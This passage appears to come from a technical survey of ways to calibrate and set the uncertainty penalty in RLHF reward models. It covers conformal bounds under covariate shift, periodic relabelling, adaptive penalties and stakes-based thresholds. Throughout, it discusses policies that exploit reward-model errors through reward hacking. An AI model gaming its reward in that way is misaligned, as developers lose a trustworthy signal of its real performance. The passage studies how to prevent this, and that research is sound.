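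The rule also removes the freedom to correct a bad uncertainty estimate, so the estimate must be well calibrated. Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the miscalibration to how reward models learn from comparisons. The usual labels record only which answer won, so an annotator who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a predicted probability and the outcome.

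The form of such a score matters. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about a language model's confidence in its own answers, proposes a training penalty equal to the gap between that confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, an honest confidence of 70% has an average penalty of 0.42, while a confidence of 100% has a lower penalty of 0.30. Squaring the gap gives the honest confidence the lower penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.30. Computing either penalty requires knowing which answers are correct, and the paper notes that this is typically unknown for open-ended text.

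### Calibrating on labelled answers

*Conformal prediction* sets an error bound from labelled examples without assuming that errors are normally distributed. To apply it to $\lambda$, developers would collect $n$ answers with known true rewards and divide each answer's overestimate by its estimated uncertainty, giving $(\hat r - r^*)/u$. They would sort these ratios from smallest to largest and set $\lambda$ to the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th. If a new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, there is at most a 5% chance that $\hat r - \lambda u$ exceeds its true reward.

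An optimised policy's answers come from a different distribution than the labelled answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) cites a paper on this problem, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues. The remedy is to weight each labelled answer by how much more probable it is under the new policy than under the old one. These weights are easy to calculate for language models, because developers can compute an answer's probability under both policies.

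However, the new answer also gets a weight, and the bound is infinite if that weight exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. Suppose developers have labelled 999 of the reference policy's answers, with an average weight of 1, and set $\alpha$ to 5%. If training has made a new answer 50 times more probable, that answer has 4.8% of the total weight and the bound is finite, but at 100 times it has 9.1% and the bound is infinite. The method therefore gives no usable bound for the answers whose probability training has increased most.

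The guarantee also applies to a random answer from a fixed policy. Training with the new $\lambda$ changes the policy, so developers would have to calibrate again, and the training will push the policy towards the 5% of answers for which the bound is allowed to fail.

The assumed correlation is easier to measure than $\lambda$, because it concerns the reference policy's behaviour, which developers can observe before training. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of that behaviour with true rewards and using the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. If 100 labels give an estimate of 0.5, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. With 1,000 labels, it narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55. But a rare disastrous answer could make the true correlation much lower, and one that the reference policy gives once in a million times has only a 0.1% chance of appearing among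 1,000 samples.

A reward model sometimes stays calibrated while a policy is trained against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge and calibrated its reward once, on answers written by four other models. The researchers then froze the judge, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it, and checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per run against an answer key the judge never saw. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat during training. The judge's probabilities also tracked accuracy about twice as closely as those of another calibrated reward.

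This is encouraging evidence that a one-off calibration can carry over to a new policy's answers, but it comes from a small policy on problems with definite answers, where developers could measure the result.

### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also regularly ask people to judge the current policy's answers, and use the judgements to retrain the reward model and reset $\lambda$. This removes much of the circularity, because people are judging answers that optimisation has produced. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models only once and leave open whether ensembles would bring similar gains under regular retraining.

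The labels are always slightly out of date because each round of training changes the policy. Finding rare failures also takes many labels. If a policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, people have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Reading the most uncertain answers first may be quicker, but it misses failures that the estimator rates as low in uncertainty. New labels also cannot correct a bias that the annotators share.

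### Penalties that adjust themselves

Other methods adjust the penalty automatically during training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* stores the reward distributions of recent answers and calculates each new answer's uncertainty by comparing its distribution with the latest ones. The uncertainty therefore adapts to the policy's current behaviour, but the developer still chooses $\lambda$. The same answer can receive different penalties at different points in training.

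*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts the reward in proportion to uncertainty about the value estimates and about people's preferences. Unlike subtracting a penalty, a simple discount would raise negative rewards. Halving a reward of −2, for example, gives −1, which makes an uncertain bad answer look better. The effect of a discount therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons between answers do not determine.

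*IR³* (2026) comes closest to choosing $\lambda$ automatically. It splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that reflects reward hacking, and sets a ceiling $\epsilon$ on the average of the hacking part. It increases $\lambda$ when the average is above $\epsilon$ and decreases it when the average is below. Developers then have to choose $\epsilon$ instead of $\lambda$, which may be easier because a ceiling on hacking has a clearer meaning than a penalty weight. However, the method can respond only to hacking it has already identified.

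### Setting the level by the stakes

Brown and colleagues argue that caution should depend on the application. A self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can be less cautious because a mistake would do less harm.

We can convert this into a penalty weight. Suppose going ahead gains 1 if the object is harmless and loses $L$ if it is not. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below $1/(1+L)$. This limit is about 9% for the vacuum cleaner, where $L$ is 10, and about one in a million for the car, where $L$ is a million. If the error in the reward estimate is normally distributed and a negative true reward means harm, these limits correspond to penalties of 1.3 and 4.8 standard deviations.

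This justifies a value of $\lambda$ without tuning, but it requires accurate probabilities far into the tail. An ensemble of five models contains no direct information about one-in-a-million errors, so the figure of 4.8 depends entirely on the assumption of normality. Showing from experience, with 95% confidence, that harm occurs less than once in a million cases would take about three million consecutive cases without harm. Finding the right level by trial is therefore least feasible in the applications that need the most caution.
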